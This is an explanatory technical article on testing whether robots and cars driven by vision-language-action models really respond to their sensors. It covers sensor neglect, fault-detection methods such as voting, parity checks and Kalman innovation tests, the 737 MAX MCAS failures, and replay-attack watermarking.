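# Verifying that robots and vehicles run by foundation models act on what their sensors report

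## What does it mean for a robot's action to rest on its sensors?

Sensor grounding means that a machine's action changes in the right way when the relevant facts reported by a sensor change. Engineers can trace this dependence through the code if they wrote every step from measurement to motor command by hand. But many newer robots and experimental cars run on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data, such as images and text from the internet, and then adapt to particular tasks. Nobody wrote the steps inside such a model, so engineers cannot trace the dependence this way. The model can perform a task well while making little use of a working camera, because patterns learned in training are often enough to predict the right action.

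All these machines work in a feedback loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the loop with a robot handling a mug. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings. A policy, the program that turns those readings into actions, selects the next movement. A controller converts the movement into commands, and motors (the actuators) carry them out. The movement changes the scene, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats. If the gripper closes without catching the mug, only the next readings can reveal the miss. If the policy's output does not depend on those readings, the robot is in effect replaying a motion without feedback, even if it has many cameras.

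Older autonomous machines split the work between modules for perception, planning and control, so an engineer could inspect what the perception module passed to the planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such intermediate output to inspect. *MANGO* (2026) describes a VLA as encoding all its inputs into one shared representation and producing actions from that. The inputs are images of the scene from external sensors, mostly cameras, a written instruction stating the task, and the machine's own state. For the kitchen robot that Zhao, Chen and colleagues studied in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), that state consists of sixteen numbers giving the position and orientation of the hand and the base, and the opening of the gripper.

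End-to-end driving models are built the same way. Alpamayo, a driving VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, takes the four latest frames from each of four cameras, a text prompt, and sixteen past positions of the car covering 1.6 seconds, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). It outputs a line of reasoning and then a path built from acceleration and curvature values, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). The driving model in *ExploreVLA* (2026) takes front-camera images, a language command, and the car's own status.

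Some of these inputs are easier to turn into actions than others. Zhao and colleagues point out that a robot's own state is the only input in the same physical space as its action. A car's speed over the last second is already close to a forecast of its speed over the next, whereas the model has to do a lot of interpretation before it can use an image to control the brakes.

### Faulty sensors, misreading and neglect

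When a robot arm closes its gripper on nothing or a car drives into a stopped vehicle, the sensor itself may be at fault, because its lens is dirty or its picture is old. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of visual robustness for robot arms, includes trials of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a real arm. When the researchers delayed one camera by a single planning cycle, the policy's success at picking up and placing an object fell from ten trials in ten to two in ten. A policy that follows its camera faithfully will fail under such a delay because it acts on an outdated picture.

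A policy can also misread a correct signal. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the vehicle's path in real driving footage. In footage like the Alpamayo models' training data, Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2's did so in 24%. The researchers suspect a bias from training, where the car in front is usually moving.

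In sensor neglect, by contrast, the sensor works and its information matters, but the action does not respond to it. Tests with inserted pedestrians came close to a pure case. The Alpamayo models mostly identified the hazard in their written reasoning but mostly failed to act on it. However, written reasoning is weak evidence of what shaped the path, so it would help to look inside the network.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated robot arms would reach for an object that had been moved. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one without changing the instruction. The arm controlled by the model π0.5 usually went to where the requested object had stood in training, even though the model's attention (the internal weights that set how much one piece of input draws on another) had shifted to the object's new position.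 By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the network's route from the instruction through the image to the action reduced this to 0, while blocking only the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64. The network contained the object's new location, which was already steering the arm a little, but a stronger association between the object's name and its old place overrode it.

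In π0, an earlier model from the same family, attention did not follow the moved object, and neither block produced a single reach. The two models look much alike from the outside, because in both the arm moves to the wrong spot. But π0 seems to have lost the visual information during processing, which is closer to misreading, while in π0.5 the information survived and was mostly overridden. The difference matters for repair, since sharper cameras or better object recognition would do little for a policy that already locates the object but moves the arm elsewhere.

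### Grounding as the result of an intervention

The definition at the head of this section becomes testable with a little notation. Write the policy as

a = f(o, s, l)

where o is the observation from the external sensors, s the machine's own state, l the instruction and a the action. Keep s and l fixed. Replace o with an observation o′ that differs in one relevant fact, such as where the cup stands, and compare f(o, s, l) with f(o′, s, l). The policy is grounded with respect to that fact if the action changes as the task demands.

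A robot's actions should respond to its sensors "as the task demands." *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits this requirement in two: the policy's actions should stay roughly the same when an irrelevant feature changes, such as the texture of the table, and should change meaningfully when the target object does. The paper measures both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But a large divergence only shows that the action changed. An arm that swings left when the cup moves right can produce a large divergence without being any better grounded. In the paper's training method, the ordinary reward for finishing the task has to teach the policy the right direction.

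For driving, Theodoridis and colleagues build the direction into the measure itself. Call the original scene S and the scene with an inserted pedestrian S′. The model produces a plan y for the first and a plan y′ for the second, and the researchers score both plans in the scene that contains the pedestrian:

effect = M(y′; S′) − M(y; S′)

Here M is a safety score. The second term gives the outcome if the model had never seen the pedestrian, so an effect of zero means that seeing the pedestrian made the plan no safer. The two scenes differ only in the pixels of the pedestrian and its shadow, so any change must come from those pixels. Grounding is a matter of degree. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, the effect was under one percentage point for a model called AutoVLA. For Alpamayo 1.5, on footage like its training data, the effect was nearly 36 points, but 62% of its plans were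 still unsafe, so a model can respond to what it sees and still respond far too weakly.

Many of these policies start from random noise and refine it into an action, so two runs on the same image give different results. A fair comparison therefore reuses the noise or compares many samples. Also, s stays fixed only for a single decision, because once the arm has moved differently, its joint angles differ too. After that, the comparison is between whole episodes.

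Correlation between the observation o and the action a is much easier to obtain than dependence, and much less informative. On recordings of people driving up to red lights, a policy that used only the car's speed would brake at nearly the right moments, because a car that has begun to slow for a light usually keeps slowing. Its output would correlate with the red light in the image without depending on the image.

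de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the misleading cue sits inside the image. Two identical networks learn to drive by copying a human. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, the other has the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road the network with the fuller view drives badly: it has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, and the light comes on because the driver brakes. In the notation of causal inference, the recordings reveal p(a | o), the probability of an action given what the camera happened to show. Safe driving needs p(a | do(o)), the probability when an experimenter sets what the camera shows. Switch the light on by hand, and the human driver's braking does not change. The example also has a less obvious moral. The confused network depends heavily on its camera,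 only on the wrong part of the picture.

Good average scores also don't show whether a model relies on its camera. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, replaced the camera image of one driving VLA with random noise and compared its predicted paths with recorded ones. The mean error rose from 0.311 to 0.323 metres, or 3.9%. Removing the image raised it by 7.1%. But in one simulated scene with a stationary vehicle ahead, the same model slowed down with the camera image and drove on without it. The image therefore mattered in that scene, though averaging over mostly uneventful driving had made its effect look small.

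### The cup that always stood in the same place

Suppose an arm learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands 40 centimetres along a table. Two different policies fit those demonstrations. Policy A finds the cup in the image and reaches for it, while policy B always reaches for the 40-centimetre mark. Both produce the same action on every training scene, so they have the same training error and succeed every time. A correlation between the cup's position and the reach can't be computed either, because neither varies. Moving the cup slightly at test time may not reveal the difference, because if the jaws open a few centimetres wider than the cup, policy B still catches it.

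Now someone moves the cup to 60 centimetres, keeping the arm's starting pose and the instruction the same. Policy A reaches the extra 20 centimetres needed, but Policy B reaches only as far as before, and its gripper closes short of the cup. We learn more about the camera's role from this one trial than from any number of successes at the old spot.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same behaviour in published models. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Its test scenes differ from its training scenes by shifts too small to notice, and leading VLAs score above 90% on it. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction, the arm still made the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. When they moved the object instead, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units of distance in the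 simulator, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

### Why a neglected camera can look like a robust one

A policy can rely too heavily on its camera. Gao and colleagues note that a reaching arm often hides the object from the camera, and a controller that stopped whenever the cup was hidden would rarely pick it up. A good controller keeps moving towards where the camera last showed the cup. This is also prediction, but it starts from a recent sighting and is corrected when the cup comes back into view, whereas policy B's "prediction" comes from training and is never corrected. Control engineers have precise rules for weighing a prediction against a measurement, and tests on the residual, the gap between the two. A good controller should also ignore irrelevant changes in the image, such as a new tablecloth or a stray spoon.

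This is where grounding and robustness come apart. Robustness to a poor image means that performance holds up when the image degrades. A policy that makes no use of the image has that property to perfection, since for any noise n

f(o + n, s, l) = f(o, s, l)

Policy B will still pick up the cup at 40 centimetres if its lens is covered. A test that only adds noise would rank it above policy A. Zhou and colleagues call stability that comes from overfitting "illusory robustness."

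The simulated results for π0.5 in *LIBERO-VPro* show the pattern when one sorts them by whether the robot ought to act differently:

| Change to the scene or image | Should the robot act differently? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.2% |
| Target object masked, partly or fully | No | 93.4% |
| Extra object of the target's colour | No | 93.0% |
| Container closed, or object in another pose | Yes | 45.5% |
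| Another object in the target's usual place | Yes | 22.3% |

The last row makes a learned prior, meaning what the model expects before it considers the present image, a much more likely explanation for the 93.4% than resilience to a blocked view. Other explanations remain possible, such as help from an unmasked part of the object. A small trial on a real arm also supports a learned prior, since success at pick-and-place fell from ten in ten to one in ten when another object was in the target's usual place.

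Even so, π0.5 does make some use of its cameras. Removing one of its two camera views cut its success to 22.7%, though this may overstate its reliance on that camera, because a blank or duplicated view is unlike anything in training and could disrupt even a policy that used the camera little. Masking the gripper and the points of contact cut success to 47.5%, which fits a policy that uses the image to guide its hand over the last few centimetres but relies largely on habits learned in training to locate the object. A policy can therefore depend on a camera for one part of a movement and neglect it in another, so a test has to specify which fact from the sensors it examines.

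## How do engineers catch a bad sensor or a controller that disregards one?

Engineers catch a bad sensor by comparing its reading with fixed limits, a second sensor, a calculation from other measurements, or the effect that the machine's own commands should have had. Most classical methods do not try to catch a controller that disregards a good sensor, because an engineer can look up how much weight a classical controller gives each reading. The main exception is a test on the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with measurements. The test raises an alarm when the predictions and measurements diverge, whichever is wrong.

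### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest checks need only the sensor's own output. A range check rejects values that cannot occur, such as a joint angle beyond the joint's mechanical stop. A rate check rejects changes that are too fast. If a joint can turn at most two radians per second, two readings taken a hundredth of a second apart should differ by no more than 0.02 radians, plus an allowance for noise. A staleness check compares a reading's time stamp with the current time. It could catch the one-cycle camera delay that ruined π0.5's pick-and-place trials, provided the camera stamps each frame at the moment of capture. A camera that keeps sending one frozen frame with fresh time stamps would pass, so engineers also look for readings that stay identical to the last digit for several seconds, which is suspicious because real sensors are noisy.

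These checks do little against a value that is wrong but plausible. The 2022 review of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner by the FAA, its US regulator, distinguishes such errors from failures that the electronics detect. The aircraft measures its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, with a small vane on each side of the fuselage. If a wire in the vane's circuit breaks, the electronics detect the fault and stop labelling the data as valid. The review calls this sensor "detected failed". If a bird bends the vane, or a workshop calibrates it wrongly, the circuit is still intact and the electronics pass on what the review calls "valid erroneous" data. The drone autopilot PX4 has the same limitation in its simpler mode, which switches to a spare sensor when data stop arriving but doesn't protect against a sensor that keeps sending inaccurate data.

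### Duplicate sensors and voting

Adding a second sensor of the same kind exposes many readings that look valid but are wrong, because the two sensors will disagree. With a third, engineers can tell which reading to discard. If three altimeters read 100, 102 and 180 metres, the average is about 127, which is not close to any of the readings, while the middle value is 102. Engineers often use the middle value because one faulty sensor can't move it far, however wrong its output is.

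Voting fails when the sensors share a cause of failure. Ice can block three identical probes at once, and fog obscures the view of every camera on a car. Voting also fails when there are only two sensors and they disagree, because neither reading has a majority. The designer then has to decide what the machine should do. It can switch off the function that needs the reading, if the machine can operate without that function, or check the readings against a different kind of instrument.

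### The 737 MAX, which had two sensors and used one

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but one of its flight-control functions, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), used only one vane at a time. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high in manual flight with the flaps up. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, each of the two flight computers read the vane on its own side, and control of MCAS alternated between the computers from flight to flight.

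On 29 October 2018, the left computer was active on Lion Air flight 610, and the left vane, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The offset had been present since early in the take-off roll, so a rate check in flight would have found no jump, and a range check could well have accepted the value. Comparing the two vanes' readings would have exposed the fault before takeoff.

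Less than five months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's, and 157 people died in the crash. No airliner climbs away from a runway at such an angle, so even a range check might have helped. The NTSB later disputed Ethiopia's account of why the sensor failed, and attributed the false reading to the vane breaking off after it hit an object, most likely a bird.

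When the left vane's reading rose, MCAS changed its command as its designers intended. Its commands did not respond to the right vane, which was a case of sensor neglect, but anyone with the design documents could have seen this without running a test.

Boeing left out the cross-check because its safety assessment did not require one. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement. According to KNKT, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 hours, and the rating did not require Boeing to do the two analyses that trace single failures through a system. KNKT argues that the right rating was "hazardous", which allows one failure in ten million hours and generally means taking measurements from two sensors.

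It is less clear how often the vanes fail. KNKT estimated one failure per million hours, based on a single failure in a young fleet. In the longer record of all 737s, the stall warning activated 25 times in more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly once every ten million hours, mostly because these sensors failed. At that rate, the sensor was about as reliable as it must be when its failure is classed as hazardous. The stronger argument for a cross-check is the damage one failure could do.

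The aircraft's software did compare the vanes for one purpose, to alert the pilots to a disagreement. According to the FAA, the alert appears when the two vanes' readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant the alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional gauge, and it did not appear on the Lion Air flights.

In the redesign, each computer reads both angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. If they agree to within that limit, the computer uses the median of the two readings and its own previous result. Including the previous result smooths out a small oscillation in one reading, but it can't determine which vane is right when the two conflict badly. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one vane, MCAS continues with the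 other alone. The FAA accepted relying on one vane because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because MCAS can now command only one limited movement each time the angle of attack rises.

### Using physics as the extra sensor

When two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, an estimate calculated from other instruments can show which one is wrong. In steady, wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of the climb. If the nose points 15 degrees up and the aircraft climbs at 8, the angle of attack should be near 7, so if one vane reads 28 and the other 7, the first is faulty. The instruments used for the calculation must be independent of the vanes. On the Lion Air aircraft, the false angle also distorted the left-hand airspeed and altitude, so a climb angle calculated from those would have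 carried some of the same error.

Engineers call this analytical redundancy: known relations between different measurements do the work of spare sensors. In 1984 Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, split fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and then deciding what they mean. They described the redundancy through parity relations, which are combinations of readings that come to zero when everything works. Write the readings as

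y = Cx + e

where x is the true state of the machine, C describes what each sensor measures, and e contains noise and any fault. Find a row of weights v for which vC = 0. Then vy = ve, so the unknown state drops out and only noise and faults remain.

Voting among the three altimeters is a simple case of a parity check. It can use two relations, r₁ = y₁ − y₂ and r₂ = y₂ − y₃, where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the readings. A fault in the first altimeter affects only r₁, a fault in the third affects only r₂, and a fault in the second affects both. Readings of 100, 102 and 180 give r₁ = −2 and r₂ = −78. Only r₂ is large, which suggests that the third altimeter is faulty.

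Parity relations can also span time. A joint's change in position over a tenth of a second should equal its measured speed times 0.1, so an error in either sensor leaves a residual. But the relation must hold for the actual machine. When a wheel spins on ice, its measured speed no longer matches the vehicle's movement, and the residual grows although both sensors are working. Chow and Willsky therefore treat the choice of relations as a minimax problem, choosing those that perform best under the worst modelling error the designer considers possible.

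Satellite-navigation receivers check for faulty measurements using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance to each satellite and solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites give just enough equations to solve for these, so a false distance produces a false position that the receiver can't detect. A fifth satellite adds a spare equation, which lets the receiver detect when the distances are inconsistent. With a sixth, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and drop the one whose removal makes the rest agree.

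If the satellites are poorly spread across the sky, one bad distance can cause a large position error while the distances still nearly agree. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a bound that an undetected position error has only a specified small probability of exceeding. When this bound is larger than the limit for the flight (0.3 nautical miles on a basic instrument approach), the receiver issues a warning even if it has found no fault. Basic RAIM assumes that only one satellite is bad, and someone who forges all the signals consistently can defeat it.

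### The Kalman filter and its innovation test

A Kalman filter carries an estimate forward in time and corrects it with each new reading. Take a trolley rolling down a corridor, with a sensor that measures its position. In one dimension the filter has two steps:

predict: x⁻ = x + (speed × time), P⁻ = P + Q

update: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻), P = (1 − K)P⁻

Here x is the estimated position and P is its variance, the uncertainty the filter calculates for it. The minus sign marks a value predicted before the new reading z arrives. R is the variance of the sensor's noise, and Q is the uncertainty that each prediction adds, for example from wheel slip. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading, from no movement at K = 0 to replacing the prediction with the reading at K = 1.

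Suppose the last estimate was 9.0 metres with variance 0.03, the trolley rolls one metre, and Q is 0.01. The prediction is then 10.0 metres with variance 0.04. The sensor has a noise variance of 0.05 and reads 11.2 metres. The gain is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, so the new estimate is 10.53 metres.

Before accepting such a correction, engineers test the residual z − x⁻, called the innovation. If the variances P⁻ and R are right, the innovation should average zero and have a variance of P⁻ + R. Its square divided by that variance should exceed 6.63 only once in a hundred readings. Here the innovation is 1.2 metres and its expected variance is 0.09 square metres, so the ratio is 1.44/0.09 = 16 and the filter raises an alarm.

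If the prediction variance is instead 0.0001 and nothing else changes, the gain falls to about 0.002, and a reading 1.2 metres from the prediction shifts the estimate by 2.4 millimetres. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 2004) gives the general rule that the gain approaches zero as the prediction variance does. This is the classical case of a disregarded sensor. It happens easily because the formula for the variance P does not contain the reading z, so the variance shrinks with every reading whether or not the readings agree with the prediction. If an engineer assumes that a parked trolley cannot move and sets the process noise variance Q to zero, about 500 readings bring the prediction variance from 0.04 down to 0.0001. If someone then pushes the trolley 1.2 metres, the filter needs roughly another 500 readings to make up half the distance.

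The test still works. Overconfidence shrinks the expected residual along with the gain, so the same disagreement now gives a higher statistic of 1.44/0.0501, or about 29.

The alarm doesn't show whether the sensor or the prediction is at fault, and the usual response is to assume it is the sensor. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a drone autopilot whose filter divides each statistic by its limit and discards the sensor's data when the ratio exceeds 1. The ratio typically stays below 0.3 in flight for good sensors. If an overconfident prediction caused the alarm, discarding the reading reduces a gain of 0.002 to zero and removes the only thing that could have corrected the prediction.

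If satellite positions disagree with the filter's estimate for long enough, usually about seven seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to the satellite values, according to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*. An adjustable radius also limits how much uncertainty in position may build up before a reset. A larger radius lets the drone tolerate larger satellite errors, but it also lets errors from the compass and motion sensors grow for longer. PX4 can instead run several filters in parallel, each on a different combination of sensors, and select the one whose data are most consistent.

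A reading can also lose its influence without any alarm. Suppose the engineer leaves the prediction variance at 0.04 but enters a sensor variance of 5 where the true value is 0.05:

| Filter setting | Prediction variance | Sensor variance | Gain | New estimate | Test statistic | Alarm at 6.63? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both variances reasonable | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 10.53 m | 16 | Yes |
| Prediction variance too small | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 10.002 m | 29 | Yes |
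| Sensor variance too large | 0.04 | 5 | 0.008 | 10.01 m | 0.3 | No |

In the last row, the filter gives the sensor almost as little weight as in the row above, but a residual of 1.2 metres now counts as ordinary noise. An engineer can still find the mistake by averaging the statistic over many readings. The average should be close to 1, and a value far below 1 means a variance is set too high.

Testing several readings together also helps catch small errors. In the overconfident filter, a steady residual of half a metre gives a statistic of 5.0, which passes the test on each individual reading. But ten in a row add up to 50, which exceeds the 99% limit of 23.2 for a sum of ten. Healthy residuals scatter around zero, so a long run on one side also suggests a problem.

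### False alarms and missed faults

A limit that healthy readings exceed once in a hundred times sounds strict. At ten readings a second it produces 8,640 false alarms a day. Raising the limit cures this, and lets more faults through. The figures below are for the filter with reasonable variances, when a fault makes the sensor read one metre too far:

| Chance of a false alarm per reading | False alarms per day | Faulty readings that pass the test |
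|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,640 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 864 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 94% |

Requiring three readings in a row above the 1-in-100 limit also cuts false alarms to about one a day, but it catches the one-metre fault sooner, after about five readings on average instead of seventeen with the 1-in-a-million limit. These figures assume that the noise in successive readings is independent and that the filter has not yet drifted towards the faulty sensor. If the filter has drifted, the residual shrinks and the fault becomes harder to detect. A slowly growing error is difficult to catch because the filter can adjust to it step by step.

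Boeing's new monitor also combines a limit with a waiting time. According to the FAA, Boeing derived the 5.5-degree limit from the vane's electrical and mechanical tolerances and from brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A tighter limit would switch MCAS off in normal manoeuvres, and a much looser one would let MCAS act on a false angle.

How sensitive a monitor should be depends on what happens after the alarm. A factory arm can usually tolerate a needless stop, which a separate safety-rated system can carry out, but a car on a motorway can't brake to a halt whenever two sensors disagree. Users will also be tempted to widen a monitor's limits or turn it off if it interrupts them too often.

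### Injecting faults on purpose

Engineers test all these monitors with fault injection, in which they deliberately give the system a faulty sensor reading. The reading may be stuck, offset, drifting, noisy, late or missing. They record whether the monitor detects the fault, how long it takes, and what the machine does in the meantime. They can do this in simulation or on real hardware, and they repeat it with faults of different sizes at different moments.

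Where engineers inject a fault affects what the test covers. When Boeing assessed the danger of an unintended MCAS activation, it put pilots in a flight simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The NTSB points out that Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. A false reading injected at the angle-of-attack vane would have produced them without anyone having to list them beforehand. KNKT adds that the simulated movement went only to 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, although MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed, and that the tests did not cover repeated activations.

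Fault injection can also reveal a controller that disregards its sensors, if the tester distinguishes this defect from the correct rejection of a bad reading. When the tester shifts the reading of one of three voting altimeters by 80 metres, the aircraft should carry on as before because the other two outvote it. The controller should respond if all three readings shift together, as though the aircraft had really climbed, and failing to do so is a serious defect.

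### A known signal in the commands

Residual tests can miss old sensor data that is replayed as if it were current. An attacker can record a factory's sensors during a quiet hour and play the recording back while tampering with the machinery, as the Stuxnet malware did. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (Ahmed et al., 2022) explains that when a process is running steadily, the replayed readings are statistically identical to genuine ones, and the attacker needs no model of the plant to produce them.

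Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence that they later developed with Sean Weerakkody in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*. It uses what the paper's subtitle calls "watermarked control inputs". The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and keeps a record of it. Genuine readings contain the effect of that signal, while a recording of earlier readings contains the effect of an old signal that doesn't match the record.

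In a simplified example, suppose that each random nudge affects only the next reading, adding a variance of 0.04, and that the ordinary residual has a variance of 0.09. With live sensors, the filter receives the nudge as an input and predicts its effect, so the residual doesn't grow. With a recording, the readings lack the new nudge's effect and contain an old one's, so the residual's variance rises to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.17. The average test statistic rises from 1 to about 1.9. One reading isn't enough to detect this reliably, but a 99% test on fifty readings would detect it about five times in six.

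Adding a watermark signal makes the machine run slightly less smoothly than it could. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, treat the size and shape of the signal as an optimisation problem that balances control performance against detection. They also give a procedure for systems whose parameters the designer does not know.

The same technique would expose a frozen camera on a robot arm, since a small deliberate wobble of the hand should show up in the picture. However, it tests only the path from command to sensor, so a policy that ignores its camera would still pass if the camera shows the wobble. Testing the path from sensor to command requires changing what the camera sees and checking whether the commands change, as in the trial with the moved cup.

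### What the methods take for granted

In a classical controller that search is hardly necessary, because an engineer can calculate by hand how much a reading affects the command. Suppose the trolley's speed command is −L times its estimated distance from a target. A reading one metre higher changes the command by −L × K, where K is the filter's gain. With L = 2, this lowers the command by 0.89 metres per second with the well-tuned filter and by 0.004 with the overconfident one.

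A VLA has no such number. An engineer can calculate how its output would respond to a tiny change in any pixel, but the result holds only near that one image. It is little help in predicting what would happen if somebody moved the cup, which changes thousands of pixels at once. The innovation test also requires an explicit prediction of the next reading, and a typical VLA outputs an action without predicting what the camera will see. A second model, trained to predict what happens next, could supply that prediction.

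Noise is also harder to describe for a camera than for a distance sensor. For a distance sensor, R is a single number that an engineer can measure on a bench. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, and fully describing how their errors vary together would take about 11 billion more. Those errors are also far from the independent, bell-shaped noise that the chi-squared limits assume, since glare or a passing hand changes a whole region of the image at once.

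Range, rate and staleness checks, duplicate sensors and fault injection all work on learned controllers with little change, because none of them depends on how the controller works inside. They can protect a VLA from a dead, delayed or badly calibrated camera. But the sensor checks would not flag policy B from the cup example, because its camera works correctly.

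## Why would a learned robot controller disregard its sensors?

A learned controller can disregard a working sensor because its training often does not penalise it for doing so. Most robot policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and developers record what the sensors reported and what the person did at each moment. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. With o for the external sensors' observation, s for the machine's own state, l for the instruction and a for the action, as before, it minimises

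loss = −Σ log π(a | o, s, l)

where π(a | o, s, l) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, and the sum runs over all recorded moments. The loss depends only on these probabilities, whichever inputs produced them, so policies A and B from the cup example score the same.

Park and Levine (2026) show in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that policies with almost identical losses can have very different success rates. They trained simulated robot arms on an endless stream of new demonstrations and changed only the scale of the input numbers, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. The resulting policies had identical information, but they behaved differently in the situations they reached when acting on their own. A loss computed on demonstrations does not measure that behavior.

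### When an input adds no information

Information theory can express how much reason the data give a policy to use an input. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, a paper first released as *BayesianVLA*, apply it to instructions. Suppose every training picture of a closed cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". A policy can then work out the task from the picture alone. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information between instruction and action, given the image v:

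I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known too. The second term cannot be negative, so the information cannot exceed the first term. If the image is enough to determine the instruction, both terms are zero, and so is the information.

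Lian and colleagues trained policies without any instructions and compared them with ordinary ones:

| Simulated test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

LIBERO Goal is the only one of these tests that uses the same scene for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The other results show that a policy can solve most of these tests without reading instructions, but they do not show that an ordinary vision-language-action (VLA) model ignores the instructions it receives.

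The argument extends to a neglected camera if the image takes the place of the instruction, but one step has to change. Simply swapping the symbols would give the limit H(o | s, l), the uncertainty about the image once the own state and instruction are known. That is never near zero, because lighting, background and pixel noise vary between recordings. But mutual information is symmetric, so it can also be written in terms of uncertainty about the action:

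I(a; o | s, l) = H(a | s, l) − H(a | o, s, l) ≤ H(a | s, l)

This holds if actions are rounded, say to the nearest millimetre, so that no entropy is negative. If the robot's own state and the instruction determine the demonstrated action, the right-hand side is zero and the image adds nothing to the prediction.

A controller doesn't need the image to find a cup that always stands at 40 centimetres. If the demonstrators instead place the cup equally often at four spots in an arc around the arm, the controller needs the image to choose between four reaches. The arm's own state is the same at the start of every recording, so only the image can resolve those two bits of uncertainty. Once the hand is moving, its position shows which spot it is heading for, and the image adds little until the gripper has to close. Even in varied data, the camera may matter at only a few moments of each recording.

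When the camera image and the robot's own state both predict the action, a policy could learn to use either one. Which one it uses depends on how training proceeds, so a policy may still use its camera even when the image adds no information beyond the robot's state.

### Why training tends to favour the robot's own state

*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks learn to use a robot's own state before they learn to use images, because the state is easier to turn into actions. In its analysis, the policy combines a contribution from the image with one from the state, and each training step adjusts the image-processing part in proportion to the remaining error. Once the policy has removed most of the error by using the state, further training changes the image-processing part very little.

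In one test, researchers had a vision-only policy carry out a simulated assembly task, but for ten steps at a time they substituted the actions of a policy that also received the robot's own state. The substitution did little harm while the arm was in mid-movement but clearly hurt performance when the arm had to locate its next target. Overall, policies that received the robot's own state performed 15.8% worse than vision-only ones, though other groups have found this input helpful.

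Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at that height and in none of 30 at either 72 or 90 centimetres. The researchers then shifted the reported hand position to compensate for the new height, without altering the images, and the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at each height. The images had contained enough information, but the unfamiliar hand position reading had overridden it. When the researchers removed the input reporting the robot's own state, the policy succeeded in 30 trials at 72 centimetres and 17 at 90. With wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 29 at 90 centimetres.

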